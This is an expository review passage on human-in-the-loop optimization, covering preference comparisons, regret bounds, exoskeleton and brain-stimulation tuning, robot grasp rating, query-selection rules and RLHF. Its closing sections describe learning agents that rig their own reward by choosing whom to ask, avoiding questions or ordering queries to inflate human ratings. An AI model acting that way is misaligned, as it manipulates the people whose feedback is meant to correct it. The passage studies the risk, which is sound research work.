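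The pair and the labeled ranking differed in both interface and optimizer. Ou and colleagues tested their optimizers on four artificial functions to check that they performed equally well, but the result they describe is that all of them beat random search, and one could still be much worse than another. Comparing the three rankings is fairer because they shared an optimizer. Among these, the labels made no detectable difference for text and a small one for photos. The shared optimizer used only the order of the options, so the distances people expressed with the labels did not influence the search.

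Average ratings are also hard to compare between interfaces. The preferential optimizers always included the current best option in the next set, which would raise the average rating in the labeled ranking even if the search found nothing better. People rated options in the labeled ranking by choosing a labeled box, while the rating interfaces used sliders.

Estimated utility has a different weakness. It rises with the amount of evidence. For example, two options, A and B, might have independent standard normal priors on their utilities, with σ = 1 in the probit rule. If a person prefers A once, the estimate for A becomes 0.40. If they choose A again, it becomes 0.60, although A is no better than before. A ranking of four options contains six pairwise results, so it can push the estimates further from zero than a single choice can. A higher estimated utility may therefore reflect more data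 rather than a better photo.

The quality measures that did not depend on the optimizer provide little support for the labeled ranking. Summaries became shorter during the search, but the number of words they shared with a human-written summary did not detectably change. Going by the signs in the table, the pair and the strict ranking led to slightly shorter summaries than the labeled ranking, although Ou and colleagues describe length as a result in favor of the labeled ranking. A better test would end every search by asking the person to compare the final result with a standard alternative, without telling them which was which.

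### How many comparisons a search needs

One might expect a search that only learns which option is better to need far more queries than one that receives numbers. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that the regret grows at the same rate in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, their method's cumulative regret after T comparisons is

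R(T) = Õ(√(Γ(T)T))

Γ(T) is the maximum information gain, the most that T queries could reveal about f under the chosen kernel. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The regret of a comparison is the probability that the best design would beat a design shown, minus one half, averaged over the two designs in the pair. For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T, so the average regret per comparison falls roughly as 1/√T.

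A calculation with two designs helps explain how this is possible. Suppose a person's ratings contain the random error that would produce the logistic choice rule. An estimate of the difference in utility from n pairs of ratings then has a variance of 3.3/n. With n comparisons, the variance is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first design. For two equally good designs this is 4/n, only about a fifth more than with ratings. For designs whose utilities differ by 4, like cookies A and C, it is 57/n, or 17 times as much as with ratings. Comparisons are therefore informative when the designs are close in utility, but very inefficient for measuring a large difference.

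The method of Kayal and colleagues takes advantage of this. It works in a few long rounds and always asks about the pair whose preference is most uncertain. At the end of each round, it drops every design that is very unlikely to be the best, so the remaining comparisons are increasingly between good designs. Earlier bounds contained a constant that reflects the least informative comparison possible, and this constant exceeds 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5. The new bound avoids it once T is large enough.

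The theorem concerns growth rates and does not show that a short search needs the same number of questions either way. With 100 candidate designs, 90% confidence, and both the bound on the size of f and the method's regularization setting equal to 1, the theorem's formula gives a regret limit of well over 200 for 20 comparisons, but the regret of 20 comparisons can never exceed 10. Kayal and colleagues also describe their match with the best possible rate for numerical feedback as informal, because that rate assumes normal errors and the logistic rule implies a different distribution. Their test on restaurant reviews derived utilities from star ratings, so nobody compared two restaurants.

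In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) extend the result to much more general classes of functions. Like Kayal and colleagues, they assume that one fixed utility produces all the answers through the logistic rule.

### Preferences that no single utility describes

A person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without answering at random. This can happen when someone scores three recipes on flavor, texture and appearance and, from each pair, chooses the one that scores higher on at least two of these.

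| Recipe | Flavor | Texture | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on flavor and texture, B beats C on flavor and appearance, and C beats A on texture and appearance. A latent utility would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible. If the person compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting utilities are all equal, and the model assigns a probability of one half to each answer, even though the person answers each of the three questions the same way every time. The theorem does not apply because it defines regret relative to a best design, and every design here loses to another.

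Chau and colleagues replace the difference f(x) − f(x′) with a general function g(x, x′) that only has to change sign when the two options swap places. This allows preferences to form cycles. Their model predicted choices better than the standard one on all their real datasets, which they take as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common. They also cite a study of search-engine rankings in which usually no option beat all the others. But pooled data can contain cycles even when each person is consistent, so neither result shows how often one person's preferences form a cycle.

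*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) models a person's choices with several utility functions instead of one. On simulated inconsistent choices, the model's accuracy rose with the number of utilities up to three, the number used to generate the data, and then leveled off. These models can describe a cycle of preferences, but someone still has to decide which recipe in the cycle counts as the best.

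Incomplete preferences are a separate problem. The theorem allows only two answers, so someone who cannot decide must still pick one, and the model treats that pick as evidence about utility. Someone who reports a tie, by contrast, has compared the options and found them equal. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) accepts a tie as a third answer and scores it as half a win. "I don't know" should not necessarily be scored the same way, because the person may lack the information to judge. Mikkola and colleagues suggest letting people say they don't know and having the optimizer avoid regions where their answers are inconsistent, but leave this to future work.

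Preferences can also change during a search. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses the example of Alice, whose preferred room temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing. If she answers some questions during a workout and others on the sofa, her choice between 17 and 22 degrees may reverse. An artist's choice between two meshes can reverse in the same way when the artist's goal changes. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, observe that most research on preference feedback assumes a fixed utility, although real preferences can vary with time, surroundings and the way the options are presented. Their method adjusts a system while people use it and responds continually to new comparisons, but its proof of convergence also assumes a fixed utility.

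Kayal and colleagues' method would be especially vulnerable to a change in what someone wants, because it never reconsiders a design it has dropped. If Alice exercises during the first round, the method may rule out 22 degrees, even though she might want that temperature once she sits down.

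## Walking and brain stimulation, where the body supplies the value

When an artist's ratings contradict each other, researchers cannot tell why from the ratings alone. Some searches avoid this problem by measuring the person instead of asking for an opinion. The function value may be the energy a person uses while walking, their muscle activity, or their test score. These values also contain errors, but researchers can often find out how large the errors are by measuring for longer or with a better instrument.

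### Energy use at different step frequencies

In *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters* (2017), Kim, Ding and colleagues searched for the step frequency at which a person uses the least energy. They wanted a method for tuning exoskeletons but tested it without one to keep the experiment simple. Nine healthy adults walked on a treadmill in time with a metronome, which the optimizer could set up to 25% below or above each person's preferred frequency. A respiratory device recorded the oxygen and carbon dioxide in every breath, and a standard formula converted these into energy use.

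Breathing responds slowly to a change in effort. Kim and colleagues modeled the response as an exponential curve with a time constant of 42 seconds. On that model, a plain average over the first two minutes at a new frequency would be off by about a third of the difference between the old and new energy use. One solution is to have people walk for six minutes and average only the last two. Kim and colleagues instead fitted the curve to 40 breaths, or about two minutes, and used the level the curve was approaching as the function value.

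The shortcut is only as accurate as the curve's fit to the person. If someone's true time constant were 60 seconds, more than a tenth of the difference from the previous setting would remain in the estimate. The previous setting would then influence the current value, as in anchoring, although nobody had made a judgment.

For comparison, the same people did a gradient descent search, which tries frequencies slightly above and below the current one and then moves toward the one that takes less energy. On a separate day, they walked at nine fixed frequencies for six minutes each, which gave a reference for the best frequency.

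| | Bayesian optimization | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | About 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Iterations until the search settled | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Walking time until then | About 10 minutes | About 21 minutes |
| Average distance from the best frequency | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Energy used during the search | 31.5 kcal | 69.6 kcal |

The differences in time and energy were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. If the best frequency lay in the middle of the range, one picked at random would be 12.5% away from it on average, so both methods did better than chance.

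Kim and colleagues worked out afterwards when each search had settled, using a stricter rule for gradient descent. Its frequency had to change by less than 0.41% between iterations, compared with 1% for Bayesian optimization. In a simulation with the 1% rule, gradient descent stopped after about 12 minutes, but with an average error of 12%. They also applied the same threshold to both methods, a 2% change in energy use. Bayesian optimization was again significantly faster, so its speed advantage does not depend on the unequal thresholds.

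Two-minute estimates of energy use can be unreliable. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021) tuned powered ankle prostheses for five people with amputations, using an evolutionary algorithm instead of Bayesian optimization. In one search, the participant walked for ten minutes with each setting. The estimate from the first two minutes typically differed from the average of the last two by about 6% of the person's energy use. The two measurements gave the same best setting out of eight in only half of the rounds.

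In three of eight searches for low energy use, the optimized setting used less energy than a generic one, and in the other five it used more. The largest saving was 3.5%, barely more than the 2–3% error that Welker and colleagues give for this kind of measurement. Noise was probably not the only cause of the poor results, because the search with ten-minute measurements ended with a setting that used 7.2% more energy than the generic one. Welker and colleagues suggest that people who cannot feel the ankle may learn more slowly how to use its assistance, or may care more about stability than about saving energy.

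### What a quicker signal gains and loses

Researchers have tried several substitutes for breath measurements. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, lists muscle activity, heart rate and combinations of physiological measures. Muscle activity responds almost at once, and sensors on the skin can record it.

Díaz, De Bock and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization ... using an EMG-based objective function*, placed eight EMG sensors on people's legs. Their formula for energy use combined the overall strength of the signals with measures of how consistently the muscles worked together. They fitted the formula to breath measurements from ten people, then used it to choose step frequencies for nine others.

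Each query lasted three minutes. After three preset frequencies, the optimizer chose one to five more by expected improvement. It stopped when its next choice was within 1% of a frequency already tried, or after 24 minutes. Everyone did the search twice, and the two searches took 15 and 16 minutes on average, with about five queries each. They ended within 6% of the person's preferred frequency.

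The search by Díaz and colleagues was no faster than the one by Kim and colleagues, whose queries took two minutes. Díaz and colleagues gave people a minute to get used to each frequency and then recorded for two more, so they did not take advantage of the signal's speed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used that speed in *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton* to cut the recording time per iteration from about 120 seconds to 25.

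The formula explained 82% of the variation in energy use in the data used to build it, and 64% in the new searches. Five of the nine participants used about 12% less energy at the chosen frequency than at their preferred one. That is a large reduction for such a small change in frequency, and part of it may come from a change in the person during the session, because the walk at the preferred frequency came before the search.

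Some of the unexplained 36% is noise in the breath measurements, and the rest comes from the muscle signal. Random errors in that signal average out over many readings, but a systematic error shifts the proxy's optimum no matter how many readings are taken, like the bias of the taster who marked down sugary cookies.

Suppose a proxy reading takes 25 seconds and the proxy's optimum is 4% away from the true one, while an energy reading takes two minutes and has no systematic error. Suppose also that five readings of either kind locate the optimum with a random error of 6%, and that this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. After ten minutes, the typical total error is 4.8% with the proxy and 6% with energy readings. After 40 minutes, it is 4.2% with the proxy and 3% with energy readings. The proxy gives the smaller error in searches shorter than about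 18 minutes.

Energy use can itself be a proxy for what the wearer wants. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, measured both energy use and comfort. Three people each tried 24 settings for three minutes per setting. They could rate their comfort once a minute, because people in pilot tests had often changed their minds during a trial. The optimizer fitted a separate Gaussian process to each measure and looked for settings at which neither measure could improve without making the other worse. One participant was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off but used the least energy when its assistance for lifting the leg was near maximum. An optimizer with only energy readings would have recommended strong assistance for this participant, however accurate the readings.

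### Two searches for a brain-stimulation setting

In *Efficiently searching through large tACS parameter spaces using closed-loop Bayesian optimization*, Lorenz, Simmons and colleagues (2019) applied a weak alternating current to people's heads. Such currents can make people see flashes of light, called phosphenes, probably by stimulating the retina. The researchers searched for the frequency and phase difference that produced the strongest flashes.

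The two studies had ten participants each. In each of 20 rounds, a participant received two five-second blocks of stimulation and pressed a button to say which produced the stronger flashes. The optimizer learned from these choices with a preference model like the one Brochu and colleagues used for images of materials. A search took about five minutes, whereas testing every combination would have taken 83 minutes in the first study and 51 in the second.

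For one electrode arrangement, where only the frequency varied, the participants' pooled answers peaked at 19 hertz, close to earlier findings. For the other two, the peaks lay between 16 and 22 hertz, with a phase difference of 0 or 30 degrees. In a simulation of currents flowing through a head, the current at the retina was also strongest at 0 degrees. This gives the participants' reports a physical check that ratings of cookies or 3D models lack.

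The participants still had to judge which flashes were stronger, but that was all they judged, so they had no preferences to construct or change. People who saw no difference had to choose at random. Lorenz and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors on three test functions, with raters who were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. The search still worked with an 80% rater on two of the functions, but on the third it tended to settle on a local peak. UCB generally handled the errors better than expected improvement, which the experiment had used.

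Lorenz and colleagues report no sham condition, in which people believe they are receiving stimulation but get little or none. Some pairs of identical blocks would also have shown whether people favored the first or second block regardless of the current. Such a bias is unlikely to have produced the main pattern, which agrees with earlier work and with the simulated currents. But this agreement does not show that the best setting found for an individual was better for that person than the group's best setting.

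*Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2025) used task performance as the function value. At home, participants watched a simplified air-traffic display and pressed a button unless two aircraft were about to collide. They did this for 20 minutes without stimulation and then for 20 minutes while a cap delivered a randomly fluctuating current. The value was the score with stimulation divided by the score without it. A UCB rule set the current's strength between 0.1 and 1.6 milliamperes, taking into account the person's baseline score and head circumference.

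Each query took 40 minutes of testing, and each person supplied at most three values, far too few to run a separate search for each person. The optimizer therefore combined 290 sessions from 103 people. The first 72 sessions used random currents, and the optimizer chose the current in the other 218.

A ratio contains the errors of both scores. If someone's true level is 0.70 throughout but they score 0.65 in the first half by bad luck and 0.70 in the second, they appear to improve by 8%. Practice or fatigue can also change the second score. If these effects are the same for every current, they don't change which one looks best, but they can make a useless current appear helpful. An optimizer recommends a setting even when no setting has any effect, so researchers need a control condition to find out whether the recommended one works.

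Cohen Kadosh and colleagues ran such a test with 37 new participants. Each received the personalized current, a fixed current of 1.5 milliamperes, and a sham current that faded out after the first minute, on different days and in varying order. Neither the participants nor the researcher who ran the sessions knew which current was being used. Overall, the three conditions did not differ detectably (p = 0.77). People with below-median baseline scores did better with the personalized current than in the other two conditions (p = 0.015), while people with higher scores showed no significant effect. Because the benefit appeared only in a subgroup, a new experiment would have to confirm it.

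The researchers also excluded 27.1% of sessions because the person's baseline scores varied by more than 20% between days. People with such variable scores performed worse on average, so the exclusions mainly affected the kind of participant who seemed to benefit. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues link the unreliable data to low motivation. The task was monotonous, and ethical concerns had ruled out rewards for performance. A task score requires no opinion, but it depends on how hard the person tries, and someone could perform badly on purpose to influence the next setting.

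### When the body changes between queries

Accurate readings can still mislead an optimizer if the body's response changes during the search. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* followed people who walked with a load while a soft exosuit assisted their hips. In the first session, switching the assistance on reduced their energy use by 6.2%. By the third session the reduction was 10.5%, and it stayed at about that level, even five months after training ended.

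An optimizer that tried one setting in the first session and an equally good one in the third could therefore record a difference of about four percentage points that came from practice, even though both readings were correct. A rater who grows more generous creates the same pattern in the data. For the exosuit, however, the later value is what matters for long-term use, so the optimizer should discount the earlier one.

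In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, older adults were also still trying out different ways of moving with the device when the experiment ended. When users are still learning, the optimizer may find the best setting for a beginner. In the study by Janwani and colleagues, the one experienced user found strong assistance comfortable, while the two newcomers preferred weak assistance. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference.

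Fatigue usually has the opposite effect, making later settings look worse. Kim and colleagues also mention rising body temperature and gradual changes in the heart and circulation during long exercise. They excluded one person whose gradient-descent search went off course, perhaps because of fatigue. The exclusion made gradient descent look better, so it does not explain the advantage of Bayesian optimization.

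Welker and colleagues suggest that a series of poor settings from the optimizer may lead people with amputations to concentrate on staying upright instead of saving energy. Their energy use at a given setting would then depend on the settings tried before it, so no single function f(x) could describe it.

Standard Bayesian optimization is vulnerable to such changes because it keeps using its oldest data. Kim and colleagues tried giving more weight to recent readings, but the optimizer then went back to regions it had already explored, and the experiments took longer. They recommend training people before the search, keeping the search short and allowing enough rest, all of which reduce the change itself. Some other optimizers instead model change over time.

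### Practicing on simulated typists

A search that needs fewer queries gives the person less time to tire. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, describes an optimizer trained on simulated people before it is used with a real one. The optimizer chose the width and height of the keys on a virtual-reality keyboard that people type on in mid-air. Typing speed made up 70% of the function value and accuracy 30%.

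The simulated typists followed Fitts' law, which predicts the time needed to move a finger to a key:

time = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the key, W is the key's smaller dimension, and a and b vary between people. A second formula described how far touches land from the center of a key. Five people typed 20 sentences each to provide realistic ranges for these numbers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a neural network to replace the acquisition function. The network received the Gaussian process's estimates and uncertainties, and it got a higher reward when it chose a keyboard close to the best one for that simulated typist.

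In the main experiment, 12 people tried ten keyboards with each of three methods. One was the new optimizer, another reused models of the five earlier typists, and the third learned from each participant in turn. The analysis found no overall difference between the methods in each person's best score so far (p = 0.307). In separate tests of the ten rounds, the new optimizer was ahead of the method with reused models in rounds two and three, and was also ahead of the third method in round three. Only the round-three result would survive a correction for testing ten rounds.

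The best score so far also rose significantly over the ten rounds, but it can never fall, so it would rise even with randomly chosen keyboards. The paper states that the new method outperformed standard Bayesian optimization and manual adjustment, but the experiment with people included neither. The evidence that it needs fewer queries than standard Bayesian optimization comes from simulations.

The optimizer has a safeguard for people who differ from the simulated typists. A second neural network predicts how well the simulated population would do with each keyboard. After each round, the software calculates a p-value for the person's actual score, which is small when the score is surprising. If the average p-value p̄ falls below 0.1, the software mixes in expected improvement, calculated from the person's own data, with the weight

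w = (0.1 − p̄) / 0.1

For example, an average of 0.04 gives expected improvement 60% of the weight. In simulations with typists outside the training range, the optimizer started well and kept improving with this safeguard, but made little progress without it. In a simpler test with artificial functions, the optimizer started poorly and then caught up with the other methods.

The real participants seem to have differed considerably from the simulated ones. If the predictions fitted a person well, the p-values would average about 0.5 and expected improvement would get no weight. The paper describes people with weights of 0.3 to 0.5 as well modeled, but those weights correspond to average p-values of only 0.05 to 0.07. Most participants had moderate weights, and a few participants' weights rose to between 0.7 and 1. The second network may have underestimated how much scores normally vary. Practice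 could also have made people faster than the simulation predicted, which would fit the weights' gradual rise over the ten rounds.

The safeguard takes effect only from the fourth query. The first three keyboards depend entirely on what the network learned from simulated typists, so an unusual user may have to type on unsuitable keyboards before the software reacts. Because the software uses only scores, it would react the same way to someone who was merely tired.

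## Robots and language models that choose what people judge

Most of the searches so far end with one recommended input, such as a recipe or a keyboard. People's judgments can also train a machine to behave well in situations that nobody has rated. Engineers fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge a behavior, and then adjust the machine by trial and error until its behavior scores well under that model. In active reward learning, the reward model's uncertainty determines which behavior the person judges next. A false report can do more damage here than in a search for a cookie recipe, because the machine tries many behaviors that only the reward model scores.

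### Ratings of a robot's grasps

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to pick up a small box. A formula for a good grasp is hard to write, but a person can easily tell a good grasp from a bad one. They asked for ratings because a rating can convey more than the single bit a comparison provides. They cite a review of psychological experiments in which people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a simple stimulus.

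The hand had 15 joints, and a model that predicted ratings from 15 joint positions would have needed many ratings. The Gaussian process instead predicted them from the forces at the fingertips. Each round of learning had four steps:

1. The robot tries 15 grasps and records the fingertip forces of each.
2. An acquisition function selects the most promising grasp from all those the robot has made so far.
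3. If the person has not rated that grasp and the model is uncertain enough about it, the robot repeats the grasp, the person rates it between −1000 and 1000, and the process returns to step 2. Otherwise the questions stop for this round.
4. The robot shifts its joint settings toward grasps with high estimated ratings.

The model counts as uncertain enough when σ(x)/σₙ > λ, where σₙ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The robot experiment used λ = 3. Unlike standard Bayesian optimization, this method leaves most grasps unrated. The person can rate only grasps that the robot has already made, since nobody knows beforehand what forces a new joint setting will produce.

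In each of three trials, the robot made 150 grasps and learned to lift the box without tilting it. The trials took 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps, and the robot could no longer repeat its best ones. Its new attempts produced forces unlike any that the person had rated, so the model's uncertainty rose and the robot asked for more ratings. It recovered without anyone telling it about the fault.

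For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward formula that aimed for a certain total force. With this formula, the robot learned to lift the box reliably in two trials, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 grasps, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The formula, which Daniel and colleagues call naive, did not include orientation. The comparison therefore shows that ratings can convey a requirement that is hard to express through forces, but not that they work better than a carefully designed formula. Using only the data from the first trial with ratings, which had six of them, the robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle.

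The test in step 3 reduces the number of ratings needed, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the prior standard deviation is s, one rating reduces the variance at that grasp to s²σₙ²/(s² + σₙ²), which is always less than σₙ². The ratio is then below 1, so with λ = 3 the robot never asks about a nearly identical grasp again, even if the rating was wrong. An inconsistent rater makes this worse by raising the estimate of σₙ, which lowers the ratio everywhere. The robot then asks fewer questions of someone whose answers it should check more often, and it asks none if σₙ exceeds a third of s.

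In a later version, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) added an acquisition function called expected policy divergence, which is based on how much a rating would change the robot's behavior. They tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

### Comparisons that people cannot answer

A robot can also learn by showing a person two movements and asking which is better. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that a popular rule for choosing the two movements scores a pair of identical movements highest.

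The rule is called volume removal. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person would like it to move, and every ideal speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely at first. The robot offers two speeds. Let p be the probability that someone with a particular ideal speed chooses the first, and let p̄ be the average of p over all the possible ideal speeds. When an answer arrives, the robot multiplies the weight of each possible ideal speed by the probability of that answer. If the person chooses the first option, a total weight of p̄ remains, so the answer has removed 1 − p̄. If they choose the second, it has removed p̄. The expected removal is

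p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This is largest, at 0.5, when p̄ = 0.5. If the two speeds are identical, everyone chooses each option half the time, so the pair reaches the maximum even though the answer provides no information.

Splitting the score into two parts shows what went wrong:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much the answer depends on the person's ideal speed, which the robot needs to learn. E[p(1 − p)] measures the randomness in the person's choice. Volume removal gives both equal weight, and a pair of identical options gets its whole score from the randomness.

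Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the pair with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(p̄) − E[H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p̄) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and E[H(p)] is the average uncertainty of a person who knows their own preference. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

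The table compares four pairs of speeds. It assumes that a person's utility falls by 1 for each meter per second away from their ideal speed, and that their answers follow the logistic choice rule.

| Speeds offered (m/s) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.495 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.500 | 0.76 |

Comparing speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 divides the possible ideal speeds at 5, as does comparing 2 and 8, so the two questions would be equally useful if people never made mistakes. But even someone who clearly prefers slow movement would choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time. Volume removal also ranks a comparison of two identical speeds above the informative comparison of 2 and 7. Bıyık and colleagues say the rule has worked in practice because the computer's search for the best question usually stops at another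 pair before it finds one with two identical options.

Fifteen participants compared movements in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and 12 compared the movements of a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each of the two rules in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart when answering those questions.

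At the end of each simulation, participants saw two movements, each optimized for one of the two learned reward functions, and they preferred the one based on information gain (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that the easier questions led to a better reward model, because people judged the resulting behavior directly. But participants were not asked any randomly chosen questions, so the study did not measure how much careful selection helps compared with random selection. In simulations, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

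The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Both the choice of questions and the stopping rule depend on the model of how people answer. If the model underestimates how hard a comparison is, the robot will overestimate how informative the answer will be.

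### How different the options should be

Under the choice rule behind the table, moving the two speeds further apart around 5 never makes the answer less reliable. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options have too little in common. They represent a person's ideal as a point and assume that people prefer options closer to it. With distances d₁ and d₂ from the ideal to the two options, the probability of choosing the first is

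P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (d₂² − d₁²) / (σ₀√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴))

The denominator makes judgments noisier when the options are far from the ideal. Someone whose ideal speed is 6, with σ₀ = 0.5, would choose the better option 63% of the time when comparing speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, 88% for 4 and 6, and 73% for 0 and 10. The most useful pair is therefore a moderate distance apart.

Nadagouda and colleagues use this model to construct a question directly, which they call query synthesis, instead of scoring every available pair. The two options lie on opposite sides of the current estimate of the ideal, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. A one-dimensional search sets the distance between them. If the options must come from a fixed collection, the software looks for an existing pair close to the constructed one. On summaries of Reddit posts, query synthesis predicted one person's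 recorded preferences about as well as a search through all the pairs, and it chose questions much faster. The other tests used artificial data and a simulated robot. None of them measured whether people answer very dissimilar pairs less reliably, which is the assumption that distinguishes the model.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, because the model is least sure of those answers. Two behaviors can be nearly tied in value without being similar, so this conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to ask easy questions. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, the information that one answer gives about a weight is proportional to p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability that the person picks the first behavior and d is the difference between the two behaviors in that feature. For identical behaviors, d is 0 and the answer gives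 no information. A fast, jerky movement and a slow, smooth one may be about equally good for someone and still differ greatly in their features, so the answer shows how that person weighs speed against smoothness. Such a choice can still be hard, and the calculation assumes that people's errors follow the choice rule even when it is.

### When asking changes the answer

All these selection rules assume that asking for someone's opinion doesn't change it. The artists who rated 3D models said that earlier results affected their ratings, so an algorithm that controls the order of its questions can also affect the answers.

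With an accurate model, an algorithm cannot expect any question to move its estimate in a particular direction. After a report y at x′, the Gaussian process revises its estimate at x as follows:

new μ(x) = μ(x) + c(x, x′) (y − μ(x′)) / (σ²(x′) + σₙ²)

c(x, x′) is the covariance between the two values given the earlier reports. Before the report arrives, its expected value is μ(x′), so the expected change at x is zero. A question can still be worth asking, because it reduces uncertainty and helps to identify the best option. The highest estimate among several options can therefore rise on average, even though no query changes the expected estimate at any fixed point.

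Suppose, however, that a person rates a grasp 0.5 when they see it alone but 0.8 when they have just watched the robot drop the box. Showing the drop first then raises the grasp's estimated value by a predictable amount, although the grasp is no better. A Gaussian process that ignores the order of the questions cannot represent this effect, so an algorithm that relies on such a model cannot plan to exploit it. A system that learns by trial and error which questions lead to high rewards could exploit the effect even if nobody intended it to. This influence would run in the opposite direction from that in the steering study, where people used their answers to influence an algorithm's questions.

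*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes machines that learn a reward function while maximizing it. It calls the learning process riggable if the machine's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the machine does, like the estimate at a fixed point above. The paper also defines a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the machine's questions can reveal but not change.

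Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. They turned it into a small grid world and trained a software agent by trial and error. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and every step subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its reward function is the average of the banker's and the doctor's. The father is closer than the mother, but they treat the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked.

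| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Score by its own reward function | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
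| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable. In the first, the agent has already learned that the mother will say "banker", so her answer contains no new information. It makes the detour anyway, because only an answer it has received can set its reward function. In the second, an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career, so it avoids asking.

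The third case is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer. The agent still does badly because it asks whichever parent is closer, and half the time the mother would have disagreed. A process can therefore keep the expected reward function constant and still let the agent choose an unsuitable source. Only the last case is uninfluenceable, because both parents' answers reflect the same fact, so it doesn't matter whom the agent asks.

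Armstrong and colleagues propose the counterfactual agent as a general remedy. Its reward function is set by what people would have said under a default procedure, so the machine gains nothing by changing what they actually say. For a robot's grasps, the default might be to show each grasp after the same reference grasp. But someone has to choose that procedure and define precisely what counts as asking. They also acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a serious drawback, because one of the main reasons to involve people is so that they can correct mistakes. The experiments used a simple artificial world and no human participants, so they show how such incentives can arise but not how often they affect real systems.

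### Comparisons of language-model responses

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two responses to a prompt and a person chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which then guides further training of the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats selecting which responses to compare as a problem of experimental design under a limited budget. It adds that a system may also select which people to ask, since they differ in reliability.

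These systems rarely use an exact Gaussian process to estimate uncertainty, because it needs a table with an entry for every pair of reports, and 200,000 reports would mean 40 billion entries. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of neural networks that start with different random settings and learn from the same choices. Where their predictions differ, the data are insufficient to determine the answer. The spread of the predictions is used in place of the posterior standard deviation, but it depends on how the networks were set up and trained, whereas a Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from a stated kernel and noise level.

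Other methods use the entropy of the language model's output to choose what people judge. *CoAct* (2026) includes this approach among the baselines for its own selection method. Entropy measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not about what people prefer. A request for a cat's name can have high entropy because many names would do, and more human choices may not reduce it.

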